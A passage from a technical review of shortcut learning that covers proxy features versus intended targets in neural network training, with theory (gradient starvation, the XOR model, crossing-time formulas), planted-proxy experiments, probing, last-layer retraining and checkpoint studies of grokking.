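They matter more later on. Let *c* be the proxy's contribution to the margin on an ordinary example. The ordinary examples push *c* up with a total weight of (1 − λ) · sigmoid(−*c*), and the counterexamples push it down with λ · sigmoid(*c*). These balance when

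*c* = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

For λ = 0.1, this is 2.2. Each counterexample then has a correction weight of 0.9, and each ordinary example has one of 0.1. All of these corrections also increase the target's weight, because the target is right on every example.

With λ = 0.1, the network in the two-input example takes about 110 units of time to start getting the counterexamples right. The proxy's contribution shrinks but settles near 1.1 rather than zero. The network gets the counterexamples right because the target's contribution is larger.

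Puli, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) that this outcome depends on the network having no other way to fit the counterexamples. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. One input always equalled the label. A second input, the proxy, was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Another 298 inputs were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. On test data where the proxy agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the proxy agreed with the label and on about 30% of the others.

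The model had memorized the counterexamples. Each of the hundred or so in the training set has its own random pattern across the noise inputs, which the model can use to distinguish it. With *d* noise inputs, adding each counterexample's noise pattern, multiplied by its label, to the noise weights raises that counterexample's margin by an amount proportional to *d*. It changes the other examples' margins only randomly, by an amount proportional to √*d*. When *d* is large, the model can therefore correct the counterexamples with little damage to the other examples' margins.

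Training leads to this arrangement because it keeps the sum of squared weights small. If a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes its weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A large proxy input needs only a small weight, and the corrections are spread thinly over many noise inputs, so both add little to the sum. Puli and colleagues proved that the proxy outweighs the target in this solution when counterexamples are rare enough, the noise inputs are numerous enough and the proxy input is large enough. Accuracy on new counterexamples is then no better than chance. This can happen even when a model doesn't have more weights than training examples, as in the experiment, where the model had 300 weights and 1,000 examples.

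In this experiment, the counterexamples supplied plenty of signal to correct the model, but the model used it to memorize them. To address this, Puli and colleagues propose losses that fall as the margin grows to a certain value and rise beyond it, so training favours equal margins. In their linear task, if there are more examples than inputs, only a model that relies entirely on the target can give every example the same margin. The penalty on squared outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues used has a similar effect. Neither remedy helps if the proxy is right on every training example, because the proxy can then produce equal margins too.

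### A target that takes longer to build

In the linear models, the target is an input that the network can use immediately, but the hypothesis about early heuristics concerns targets that the network must first learn to compute. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, from the first training step to the resulting test accuracy.

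Every input in their model is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or, or XOR. Neither number alone carries any information about the label. The third number is the proxy, which equals the label except on a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. A network of *p* neurons computes

*f*(*x*) = (1/*p*) Σ *a*ⱼ · max(0, *w*ⱼ · *x*)

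Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The smallest such network that computes XOR perfectly has four neurons. Training adjusts both the input weights *w*ⱼ and the output weights *a*ⱼ, and every step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network can't memorize the counterexamples as Puli and colleagues' model did.

LaBonte and Muthukumar track how much of each neuron's input weight lies along the proxy and how much along the direction that XOR requires. Training goes through three phases.

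Phase Ia is very short, lasting on the order of √(log *d*/*d*)/η steps. Some neurons start with proxy and output weights of opposite signs, so they push the network's output away from the proxy's prediction. By the end of the phase, the two signs match in every neuron.

In Phase Ib, which lasts about log log *d*/η steps, the proxy weights grow exponentially. The push on a neuron's proxy weight is roughly *a*(½ − λ), so a larger output weight makes the proxy weight grow faster, and vice versa. The XOR weights also grow exponentially, but from a much weaker start. A neuron gets a useful push towards XOR only from examples where the noise nearly cancels and the first two inputs decide whether the neuron switches on, which makes the initial push in the XOR direction smaller by a factor of about √*d*. The proxy leads at this stage because of its stronger start, not because it suppresses XOR. By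 the end of the phase, the network's answer on a typical input matches the proxy.

Suppression begins in Phase II, which takes up most of the training. Write *m̄* for the average size of the margin, positive on ordinary examples and negative on counterexamples. The proxy weight now changes at each step by about

η · *w*_proxy · (1 − λ − sigmoid(*m̄*))

The bracket shrinks as the margin grows, so the proxy's growth slows. For the XOR weight, each step adds at most an amount of order

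η · e^(−*m̄*) · *w*²_proxy · *w*_XOR

plus a very small constant term. The factor e^(−*m̄*) is the correction weight on ordinary examples, and it suppresses the target. The square of the proxy weight works in the other direction, but it grows only in proportion to the margin, and the exponential wins.

The main theorem states that, if λ is far below 1/log *d*, accuracy tends to 1 on inputs where the proxy is right and to 0 on counterexamples as *d* grows. Guessing would give 50% on counterexamples, so the network is following the proxy. The result holds after about as many training steps as the same kind of network takes to learn XOR without a proxy in an earlier proof by Margalit Glasgow, so the proxy evidently prevents the network from learning the target in that time. But the theorem doesn't rule out that the network would learn XOR later.

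The condition on λ comes from Phase II. By the end of that phase the margin is about log log *d*, so the correction weight on ordinary examples is about 1/log *d*. If counterexamples make up a larger share than that, they start to reduce the proxy weight more than ordinary examples increase it before the phase ends. The proxy weight then stops growing and the proof no longer applies. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of Phase I holds for any fixed λ below one half, so their finding that the network learns the proxy first is much more general than their finding that the proxy ends up dominating.

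### When counterexamples are common enough

LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations but no full proof for the case where the share of counterexamples stays fixed as the problem gets larger. They trained networks of ten neurons on inputs of 100 numbers, with batches of 5,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.05. At λ = 0.1, the run followed the three phases, with the XOR weights strongly suppressed. At larger shares, the proxy weights rose and then fell, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500.

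Neurons with large XOR weights had small proxy weights, and vice versa, a separation that Qiu and colleagues had already seen in experiments. As λ increased, more neurons learned XOR. In simulations with 50 neurons, the networks eventually classified both ordinary examples and counterexamples perfectly at large λ. The networks learned the proxy first, and some proxy neurons always remained, but they no longer determined the output, at least on counterexamples like those in training.

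A simplified version of the theory gives the time at which the target overtakes the proxy. It has one neuron with a proxy weight *u*, a target weight *w* and an output weight equal in size to *u*. While *w* is tiny, the margin is *u*² on ordinary examples and −*u*² on counterexamples. The proxy weight stops changing when *u*² reaches

γ\* = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is the same balance point as in the two-input example. There, an ordinary example has a correction weight of λ and a counterexample has a weight of 1 − λ. Averaged over the data, the correction is

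(1 − λ)λ + λ(1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ)

The target weight grows in proportion to its own size, to the average correction and to the square of the output weight, which is γ\*. It therefore grows exponentially at the rate

*R* = 2λ(1 − λ)γ\*

and, from a starting value *w*₀, it equals the proxy weight at time

*τ*\* = ln(√γ\* / *w*₀) / *R*

A starting value of 0.001 roughly matches the simulations, which spread initial weights of total length 0.01 over 100 inputs. Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

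| Share of counterexamples, λ | γ\* | *R* | *τ*\* for *w*₀ = 0.001 | *τ*\* for *w*₀ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 18 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.0910 | 84 | 160 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.0138 | 571 | 1,071 |

Making counterexamples a hundred times rarer makes the network take about 31 times as long to learn the target. Each counterexample still has a correction weight close to 1, but there are fewer of them. The ordinary examples remain numerous, but the proxy grows further when counterexamples are rarer, which lowers each ordinary example's correction weight to λ. The total correction from each group therefore shrinks almost in proportion to λ.

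The delay is less than a hundredfold because γ\* also enters the growth rate. A stronger proxy comes with a larger output weight, which speeds up everything the neuron learns. This speedup may not occur in a real network, since in the simulations the target grew mostly in neurons where the proxy was weak. The starting value matters much less than λ. Making it a thousand times smaller only about doubles the time, because the growth is exponential.

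The formula assumes that the proxy starts at its balance point and ignores the target's effect on the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that each simplification has a modest effect. Starting from the end of Phase I instead adds the time the proxy needs to reach that point, and the target's effect on the margins matters only shortly before the crossing. The reduction to one neuron is more serious, so the formula is better suited to comparing values of λ than to predicting the step at which a particular network will change.

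Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, reach a similar relation for squared-error loss. They study two-layer networks with very small initial weights, which learn features one at a time. A neuron whose weights are still close to zero grows according to its *utility*, the correlation between its output and the residual, which is the error left by the neurons already active. Once the neuron is large enough to affect the network's output, the active neurons readjust and leave a new residual for the rest.

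Suppose the active neurons have learned the proxy *z* as well as squared error allows. Their output is (1 − 2λ)*z*, the residual is *y* − (1 − 2λ)*z*, and the correlation between the target and that residual is

1 − (1 − 2λ)² = 4λ(1 − λ)

This is the average correction in the XOR model, apart from a factor of two. Under either loss, how long the proxy dominates thus depends on how much of the remaining error the target could remove. Kunin and colleagues' proof that their step-by-step account matches gradient descent covers only one simple kind of linear network, in the limit where starting weights and learning steps shrink to zero. For other cases, they rely on close agreement with experiments.

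### Noise from small batches

The XOR theorem requires very large batches, so that each step closely follows the average gradient. Li, Gai and Zhang argue that small batches change the outcome. They model training as a repeated game in which each training example is a player that can use its gradient to train either a target subnetwork or a proxy subnetwork. A player's payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population.

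Under the model's assumptions, the population settles on the proxy when every step uses the full training set, but on the target when each step uses a random batch. In a small batch, some examples are mostly among others that train the target, so the target strategy can earn its higher payoff before it is common in the whole population. Noise in the data favours the proxy once the noise exceeds a certain level.

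The model assumes much of what one would want to explain, since it starts with the two subnetworks already in place and postulates the rule by which strategies spread instead of deriving it from gradient descent. Li, Gai and Zhang also note that the target may lose in practice even with small batches, because fitting noise reduces its advantage and an early lead for the proxy can be hard to reverse.

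On the coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the networks' reliance on colour. After full-batch training, the examples' gradients still separated by colour, but after training with batches of 128, they separated by digit class. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones. That difference is small, and colour matches the answer in most of those images, so it is weak evidence about reliance on colour. The experiment suggests that the crossing-time formula, which leaves out sampling noise, may be too pessimistic for small batches.

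### What the models leave out

The XOR proof covers only two layers, and LaBonte and Muthukumar consider it difficult to extend to three or more. A deep network can build a feature in stages, so parts learned for a proxy might be reused to compute the target, but none of these models allows for that. The XOR analysis also has a single proxy and a single target, so it cannot describe a large bag of heuristics in which rules compensate for one another's errors. It also omits weight decay, which can keep changing a network after its errors have almost gone and plays a part in grokking.

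These mathematical models begin with small random weights, whereas a pretrained language model may already represent the target. In the one-neuron formula with λ = 0.01, raising the starting value from 0.001 to 0.5 cuts the crossing time from 84 to about 16. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a small target weight. Pretraining may also have strengthened the proxy.

When an agent acts on the world, λ is no longer a fixed property of the data. The greenhouse controller, for instance, encounters a counterexample only when moist soil fails to produce growth, and its watering decisions affect how often that happens. If such failures are rare, λ stays very small and the crossing time is longest. An agent that explores widely, however, may produce many more counterexamples than a fixed data set would contain.

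Finally, on some tasks the loss never comes near zero. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so a language model always receives some correction. This alone doesn't ensure that a network relies on the target. Suppose 10% of the labels in the two-input example are flipped at random while the inputs stay the same. The total margin now stops growing at 2.2 and the loss stays well above zero, but the proxy still contributes a hundred times as much to the output as the target does. Neither feature can predict which labels are flipped, so these errors don't shift the network from one feature to the other. The target can gain on the proxy only if relying on the target would remove some of the remaining errors.

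## Experiments with proxies planted in the training data

The equations in the previous section take the strengths of the proxy and the target as given. To test which one a real network relies on, experimenters can build the training data themselves. They put two features into every input, one easy to learn and one harder, so that both predict the label. After training, they give the network inputs where the features disagree, such as ones that combine the easy feature of one class with the harder feature of the other, and check which feature its answers follow.

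This test shows which feature the network uses. To find out which features the network represents, researchers freeze it, record the activity in one of its layers and train a probe, usually a linear classifier, to recover a feature from that activity. A probe can succeed even when the feature has no effect on the network's answers.

### A digit above a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made each image by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. They used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Either half of the image is nearly enough to tell the classes apart. GoogLeNet, a standard image-recognition network, reaches 95.4% accuracy on the cars and trucks alone.

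GoogLeNet and three other standard networks scored 100% on the stacked images. Shah and colleagues then shuffled the photographs so that they no longer matched the label. Accuracy didn't change, and the networks' confidence scores hardly moved. Shuffling the digits instead lowered accuracy to chance. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) later repeated the experiment with another network, ResNet-18, and found that its answers matched the digit about 99% of the time.

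These images contain no counterexamples, so a network that uses only the digit never makes a mistake that training could correct. A companion experiment included counterexamples. Its inputs were lists of 50 numbers. One noisy number could separate the classes with a single threshold, but with only 95% accuracy. Each of the others could separate them perfectly, but this took six thresholds because the classes alternated in seven bands along its range. Networks reached 100% accuracy on test data when trained without the noisy number, but only about 95% when trained with it, and they then ignored all the banded numbers. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help.

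The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training examples, higher than they could have scored using the noisy number alone. They must have memorized most of the exceptions, much as Puli and colleagues' linear model did. Averaging several independently trained networks did not make them use the neglected features, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail.

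### What makes a feature easy

Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that they could predict which feature a network would favour without knowing the boundary, from how well a probe could read each feature before training. They drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. A probe could read colour best from networks with random parameters, then shape, then texture. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture.

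Although the losing feature predicted every label, it was harder to decode from some layers after training than before. Gradient starvation can explain why a feature stops growing, but not why it shrinks, as this one did. When one visual feature predicted the label perfectly and another matched it only some of the time, training always strengthened the perfect predictor.

Networks did not always prefer the more reliable feature, however. In a second experiment, the inputs were 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a harder one that required an exclusive-or. A five-layer network preferred the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time and the hard one was right 90% of the time. The probe could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did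 little better. This is some of the best evidence that a proxy can keep a network from representing the target at all, although the network had only 256 training examples to learn the harder rule from.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier work had often mixed together. *Predictivity* is how often a feature indicates the right label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Their simplest inputs had the form

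*x* = αₚ*z*ₚ*w*ₚ + αₜ*z*ₜ*w*ₜ

where *z*ₚ and *z*ₜ are the values of the proxy and the target, *w*ₚ and *w*ₜ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and the factors αₚ and αₜ set how large each feature appears. Raising αₚ makes the proxy more available without making it any more informative.

Some reliance on the proxy is correct in this setting, because two imperfect clues are better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore scored each network from −1 (it follows only the target) to +1 (it follows only the proxy) and subtracted the score of the best possible classifier:

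shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

In one example, the bias was 0.53. When each feature was right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. When the proxy was 64 times as large as the target, networks still relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear models had almost none.

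The linear result differs from the two-input example in the previous section, where a linear model drew nearly all of its output from the larger input. In that example the inputs always agreed, so many weightings fitted the data, and the sizes of the inputs determined which one training found. In these data, each feature is sometimes wrong when the other is right, so the loss has a single best weighting, which a linear model can find. Hermann and colleagues also proved that very wide two-layer networks favour the more available of two equally predictive features if their neurons are nonlinear. The proof depends on several approximations, and the preference appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity, so it gives little indication of how large the effect should be.

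The number of pixels a feature covers also affects its availability. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. Size may also help explain why networks rely on the landscape behind a bird to classify it. When Hermann and colleagues shrank the background or removed its colour, networks became better at classifying birds in the wrong habitat.

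### Delay, persistence and separate subnetworks

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tracked both features through training in *Complexity Matters*. The target was the parity of ten bits, meaning the product of ten numbers that are each +1 or −1, and the proxy was the parity of four other bits. Changing a single bit reverses a parity, so a network gets little guidance until it has found all the relevant bits, and longer parities are much harder to learn. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and received fresh examples throughout, so it could not memorize the counterexamples.

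Simpler proxies delayed the target more, but even a proxy almost as complex as the target caused some delay. Making counterexamples rarer had little effect up to a threshold and a very large effect beyond it. This is partly because a fully learned proxy multiplies the gradient for the target by 4λ(1 − λ), as with squared-error loss in the previous section. This factor is 0.96 at 40% counterexamples, 0.36 at 10% and 0.04 at 1%. Even at 1%, the network eventually learned the target perfectly, which is consistent with the XOR theorem.

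Learning the target did not remove the proxy. With 40% counterexamples, the proxy faded as the target grew, but with few counterexamples it remained, even when Qiu and colleagues penalized large weights. The loss itself gives the network a reason to keep it. Suppose the target already adds a large amount *g* to the margin of every example. The proxy adds *c* to the margin of ordinary examples and takes *c* away from that of counterexamples. The pushes on *c* balance when

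(1 − λ)e^(−*g*−*c*) = λe^(−*g*+*c*)

so *c* = ½ ln((1 − λ)/λ). The target's contribution cancels out. The best value of *c* is half of what it was when the network had only the proxy: 2.3 at 1% counterexamples and 0.2 at 40%. A network can thus give the right answer on every counterexample and still have a working proxy rule that lowers its confidence there.

Nearly all the neurons that learned the proxy kept responding to it, while other neurons gradually came to respond to the target. This suggests that the network learned the target separately rather than refining its early rule. But the proxy and the target used separate bits, so the network had little to gain from reusing parts of that rule.

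The order of learning was also less clear with staircase functions. A staircase function adds the first bit, the product of the first two, the product of the first three and so on, and outputs the sign of the total. Learning each term helps the network find the next. With a seven-bit staircase as the proxy and a fourteen-bit one as the target, the network learned parts of both at the same time. This is a problem for popular repair methods that stop training a first network early, treat its mistakes as the counterexamples and give them more weight in a second round of training. On the staircase data, the examples these methods selected overlapped poorly with the real counterexamples, and accuracy on the hardest group did not improve. Networks therefore tend to learn the proxy first when the target is much harder, but may not when both features have easy parts.

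### Represented but little used

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) presented the main challenge to the early findings in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used Waterbirds, the set of land and water birds mentioned earlier, in which 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird in the wrong habitat. They also made versions with different shares of mismatched images and one with plain grey backgrounds. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

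| Training images | Test images with backgrounds | Test images with grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any mismatches scored 38.4% on its worst group, yet it recognized birds almost perfectly once the misleading background was removed. Its output was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, so the two features contributed almost independently. In the last row, a network trained without landscapes, which could not have learned to rely on them, also lost 20 points when they were present. Some of the drop in the second row may therefore come from visual clutter.

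These networks had also begun with parameters from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which could have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network, ResNet-20, from scratch on images made of two stacked parts. The top part was the proxy, a 0 or 1, and the bottom part was the target, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They tested the networks on images with the top digit blanked out, but a network could still base its answer on the blank square, which looks more like a 1 than a 0 because it has few white pixels. For this reason, they also used a probe.

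When the digit matched the label on 95% or 99% of the training images, the probe recovered all three targets almost as accurately as a network trained on the target alone. When the digit always matched, the network got every image in its worst group wrong, but the probe still recovered the 7s and 9s and the clothing with high accuracy, though not the cars and trucks. The result from Shah and colleagues was correct, but they had used digits combined with cars and trucks, which was the most extreme case.

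The probe's result also suggests that refitting the last layer could reduce a network's reliance on the proxy. The last layer's output is *w* · φ(*x*), a sum of the features φ(*x*) computed by the earlier layers, weighted by *w*. Kirichenko and colleagues kept φ fixed and refitted only *w*, using a small set of images in which the proxy no longer predicted the label. This matched or beat more elaborate methods on the standard tests. Qiu and colleagues later found that refitting works because it mostly reduces the weights on the neurons that respond to the proxy.

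In most of the cases Kirichenko and colleagues studied, the network formed the target feature, but the proxy still decided the answer. This counts against a strong version of gradient starvation, in which an early rule prevents the network from ever forming the target feature. It fits the claims that early rules persist and steer behaviour better than it fits the claim that the target has no representation. It also weakens one step in *Value Formation*, since a network that lacks a node for the target when its heuristics form may well acquire one while those heuristics are in control. The results don't contradict the claim that networks learn the proxy first, because the study looked at networks after training.

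A probe's score means little, however, without the score for an untrained network as a comparison. Hermann and Lampinen also used pictures of large letters composed of small ones, with 23 possible letters. A probe identified the letters with over 60% accuracy from a layer of an untrained network, where guessing would give about 4%. In the refitting experiments, the network contained the information needed to follow the target, but the refitted layer learned to use it from examples in which proxy and target disagree, which the original training lacked.

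### Newer measurements of features during training

In 2026, Fazla and Hashemi trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and periodically tested it on pictures of land birds on land, on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone. The output for the backgrounds settled much sooner than the output for the birds. They used this difference to choose better training data. A first network gives extra weight to images it already classifies easily, which exaggerates its reliance on the background. A second network trains with the first one's predictions added to its own output, so it gains little by learning the background again. The first network's loss then measures how hard each background is, and the second's measures how hard each bird is. Training an ordinary network on a tenth of the images, chosen with these scores, raised its accuracy on the worst group by 11.33%. The method assumes that the network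 learns the proxy first, but Qiu and colleagues' staircase experiment shows that this isn't always true.

Li, Gai and Zhang tracked the rise and fall of a network's reliance on colour in the coloured digits described earlier. They compared pairs of images. A network that relies on colour will wrongly give the same answer to two images that share a colour but belong to different classes, and different answers to two images of the same class that differ in colour. Their measure of bias for this task is the average of the error rates on these two kinds of pair. It is 1 for a network that follows only colour and 0 for one that follows only the digit.

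Colour dominated at the start of training, but the digit overtook it later, as the crossing-time formula predicts when 10% of the examples are counterexamples. Adding random noise to the images kept colour dominant, although the noise contained no information about the answer. A likely reason is that the network could fit the counterexamples by memorizing their noise instead of learning the digits.

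After training, Li, Gai and Zhang refitted the last layer twice, once to predict colour and once to predict digit class, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero. Only four of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer were needed, three that responded to digit class and one that responded to colour. The network had therefore kept its early colour rule in a separate neuron after it had switched to relying on the target.

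The case with cars and trucks remained the hardest, because the digit is always right and even the probe had failed there. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got a network to use the photographs by blocking whatever it had learned before. The method relies on a standard way of splitting a weight matrix into simple parts:

*W* = Σ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

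Each part responds to one input pattern, *v*ᵢ, and σᵢ is its strength. After training a four-layer network, Yunis saved the three strongest patterns in each layer, reset the network and trained it again on the same images. In the new round, he removed the saved patterns from every gradient step:

∇*W* ← ∇*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

The columns of *V* are the saved patterns. He removed these patterns from the weights too, and after each round he added three more per layer to the list.

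In the first rounds, swapping the digits between classes made almost every answer wrong, while swapping the photographs changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced error rates above 70%, and swapping the digits produced fewer errors than guessing would. The strongest patterns in the first layer initially detected whole digits, then finer and finer curves. The photographs started to affect the answers once the method had blocked most of the useful information in the digits.

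Two simpler alternatives failed. One treated each gradient as one long list of numbers, ignoring its matrix structure. The other was Muon, a recent optimizer that gives relatively more of each update to weaker patterns. A probe on the middle layers told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds. That gain is roughly the size of the reported uncertainty, so the exchanged images are much better evidence.

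Yunis's method makes networks find different features, but it can't identify which one is the target. If the digits had been the intended target, the method would have steered the network away from the right answer, and error on ordinary test images did rise over the rounds. On larger image networks, Yunis found that groups of networks trained this way were hardly better than groups that differed only in their random starting parameters. A probe on an unfamiliar task scored 30.4% with the first kind of group and 29.8% with the second. Penalizing networks for representing images in similar ways helped more, but with language models, no version of that penalty beat groups that differed only in their random starting parameters.

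### Planted and natural proxies

In all of these studies, the experimenters had to decide in advance what the features were. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the field's reliance on partly artificial images to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. In a stacked image, a horizontal line separates the features. A medical record or a conversation has no such boundary, and one piece of evidence may belong to both the proxy and the target. The subnetworks in these experiments may be distinct partly because the experimenters separated the features so cleanly in the inputs.

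The planted proxies are also poor stand-ins for upstream correlates. A 1 placed above a photograph doesn't affect whether the photograph shows a car or a truck. Even in Waterbirds, the researchers pasted the birds onto the landscapes, so a program setting determines the link between bird and habitat. The networks' answers also don't change what they see next, unlike the moves of a game-playing agent in CoinRun.

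The share of counterexamples accounts for much of the disagreement between the studies. The stacked digits and photographs originally had none, Waterbirds has 5% and the coloured digits have 10%. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, 1% was enough for the network to represent even the cars and trucks well. The share may be unknown for a natural proxy, because counting counterexamples requires knowing what the proxy is. Last-layer retraining also requires knowing the proxy, because the examples must be balanced to break its correlation with the target.

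## What checkpoints show about rules learned early and later replaced

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's parameters that researchers save partway through training. They can test each checkpoint as they would a finished network, and comparing the results shows which abilities the network gained or lost, and when. If nobody has planted a proxy, researchers first need a way to identify the rule an early checkpoint follows.

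### Simple statistics come first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In one task, the network had to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs from the last five. The researchers measured success by the mutual information I(*F*; *Y*), the number of bits that a prediction *F* supplies about the label *Y*. On a balanced two-class task, a classifier that is right 80% of the time supplies 0.28 bits, and a perfect one supplies 1. The part of the network's success that a linear classifier's answer *L* can explain is

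μ = I(*F*; *Y*) − I(*F*; *Y* | *L*)

where the last term is what the network's prediction adds for someone who already knows *L*.

The linear classifier explained nearly all of the network's success until the network did about as well as the best linear classifier. At that point, it explained 80% on the CIFAR-10 task, while an artificial classifier with the same accuracy but random errors explained only 31%. The 80% may be slightly too high, because several linear classifiers do equally well on this task and the researchers chose the one that agreed best with the network. Small networks of two, four and six layers then explained successive stages in the training of an 18-layer network, though these stages overlapped more.

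Nakkiran and colleagues also concluded that the network retains the linear classifier, because μ stayed level after training error reached zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network that is always right has the same μ whatever rule it uses, since *L* adds no information to answers that are already correct. The level μ shows that the network kept getting right the images that the linear classifier gets right, but it may have been using a different rule by then.

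Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained networks on imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest of the three main imitations preserved only each class's average image and the way pairs of pixels vary together. For about the first 50 steps, a ResNet-18 trained on it did as well on real CIFAR-10 images as one trained on CIFAR-10 itself. With the other two imitations, which were more realistic and came from image-generating networks, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A network pretrained on ImageNet learned faster but showed the same order, so pretraining doesn't necessarily remove the early phase.

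The same researchers mathematically analyzed a single neuron, whose decision boundary is always a straight line. At first, the line depends only on the difference between the two class averages. It then turns to reflect how the inputs vary together, and finally to reflect finer structure. The function never becomes more complex, but it depends on more of the data's structure as training continues. Because the neuron has only one set of weights, each better rule overwrites the previous one. In Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments, by contrast, the network had spare neurons and learned the target alongside the proxy.

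Two networks can have equal accuracy without using the same information, so in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing the checkpoints on altered ones. In one test, they shifted an image's average colours and pixel correlations to those of another class, while changing the image as little as possible. After 1,024 steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of these images to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. By the end of training, the figure had fallen, often to below 10%. In another test, they used random images that shared a class's simple statistics but had no other structure. On some datasets, certain networks early in training classified those with independently drawn pixels more accurately than real photographs.

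Belrose and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, on two kinds of artificial text. In unigram text, each token (a word or piece of a word) appears with its overall frequency in the training data, regardless of its neighbours. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. The models' loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between training steps 64 and 256, first for unigram text and then for bigram text, and rose until about step 1,024.

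Later the loss fell again, but the early rule probably had not returned. At the early low point, the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, had about the same loss at every position in a text. This time its loss fell from the beginning of each text to its end, so the model was adapting to the text's unusual statistics without any change in its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

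These results support the claim that networks learn proxies first, if a class's typical colours or a word's usual neighbour count as proxies. They are evidence against a general claim that early rules keep determining the network's output. But word frequencies leave a language model with a lot of error, as average colours do an image classifier, so gradient descent could always reduce the error further by moving beyond them. A better test of whether early rules persist is a network whose early rule already fits the training data almost perfectly.

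### Grokking

Grokking is a case of a rule learned early and later replaced. Power and colleagues first saw it in small networks trained on arithmetic. The networks' accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100% long after they had fitted the training set, without any new training data.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside one such network, a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. This means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, much as a clock adds hours modulo 12. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

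The finished network turns addition into rotation. For a frequency *k*, it represents each number *a* as a point on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/113. It combines the points for *a* and *b* into one at the angle for *a* + *b*, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then scores each possible answer *c* by

Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where the sum runs over five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. With *k* = 14, for instance, an answer that is too small by 8 scores 0.998. The other frequencies disagree with that answer, and if all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, against 5 for the right one.

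Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output to measure how well the network did on the training set without the algorithm. Separately, they kept only those frequencies to see how well the algorithm did alone. Training went through three phases.

- **Memorization, epochs 0 to 1,400.** (An epoch is one pass through the training set.) Training loss fell quickly, and removing the five frequencies made little difference.
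- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss stayed flat, but removing the frequencies did more and more damage. The network was shifting from stored answers to the algorithm, even on sums it already got right.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorized solution faded, the weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly fell.

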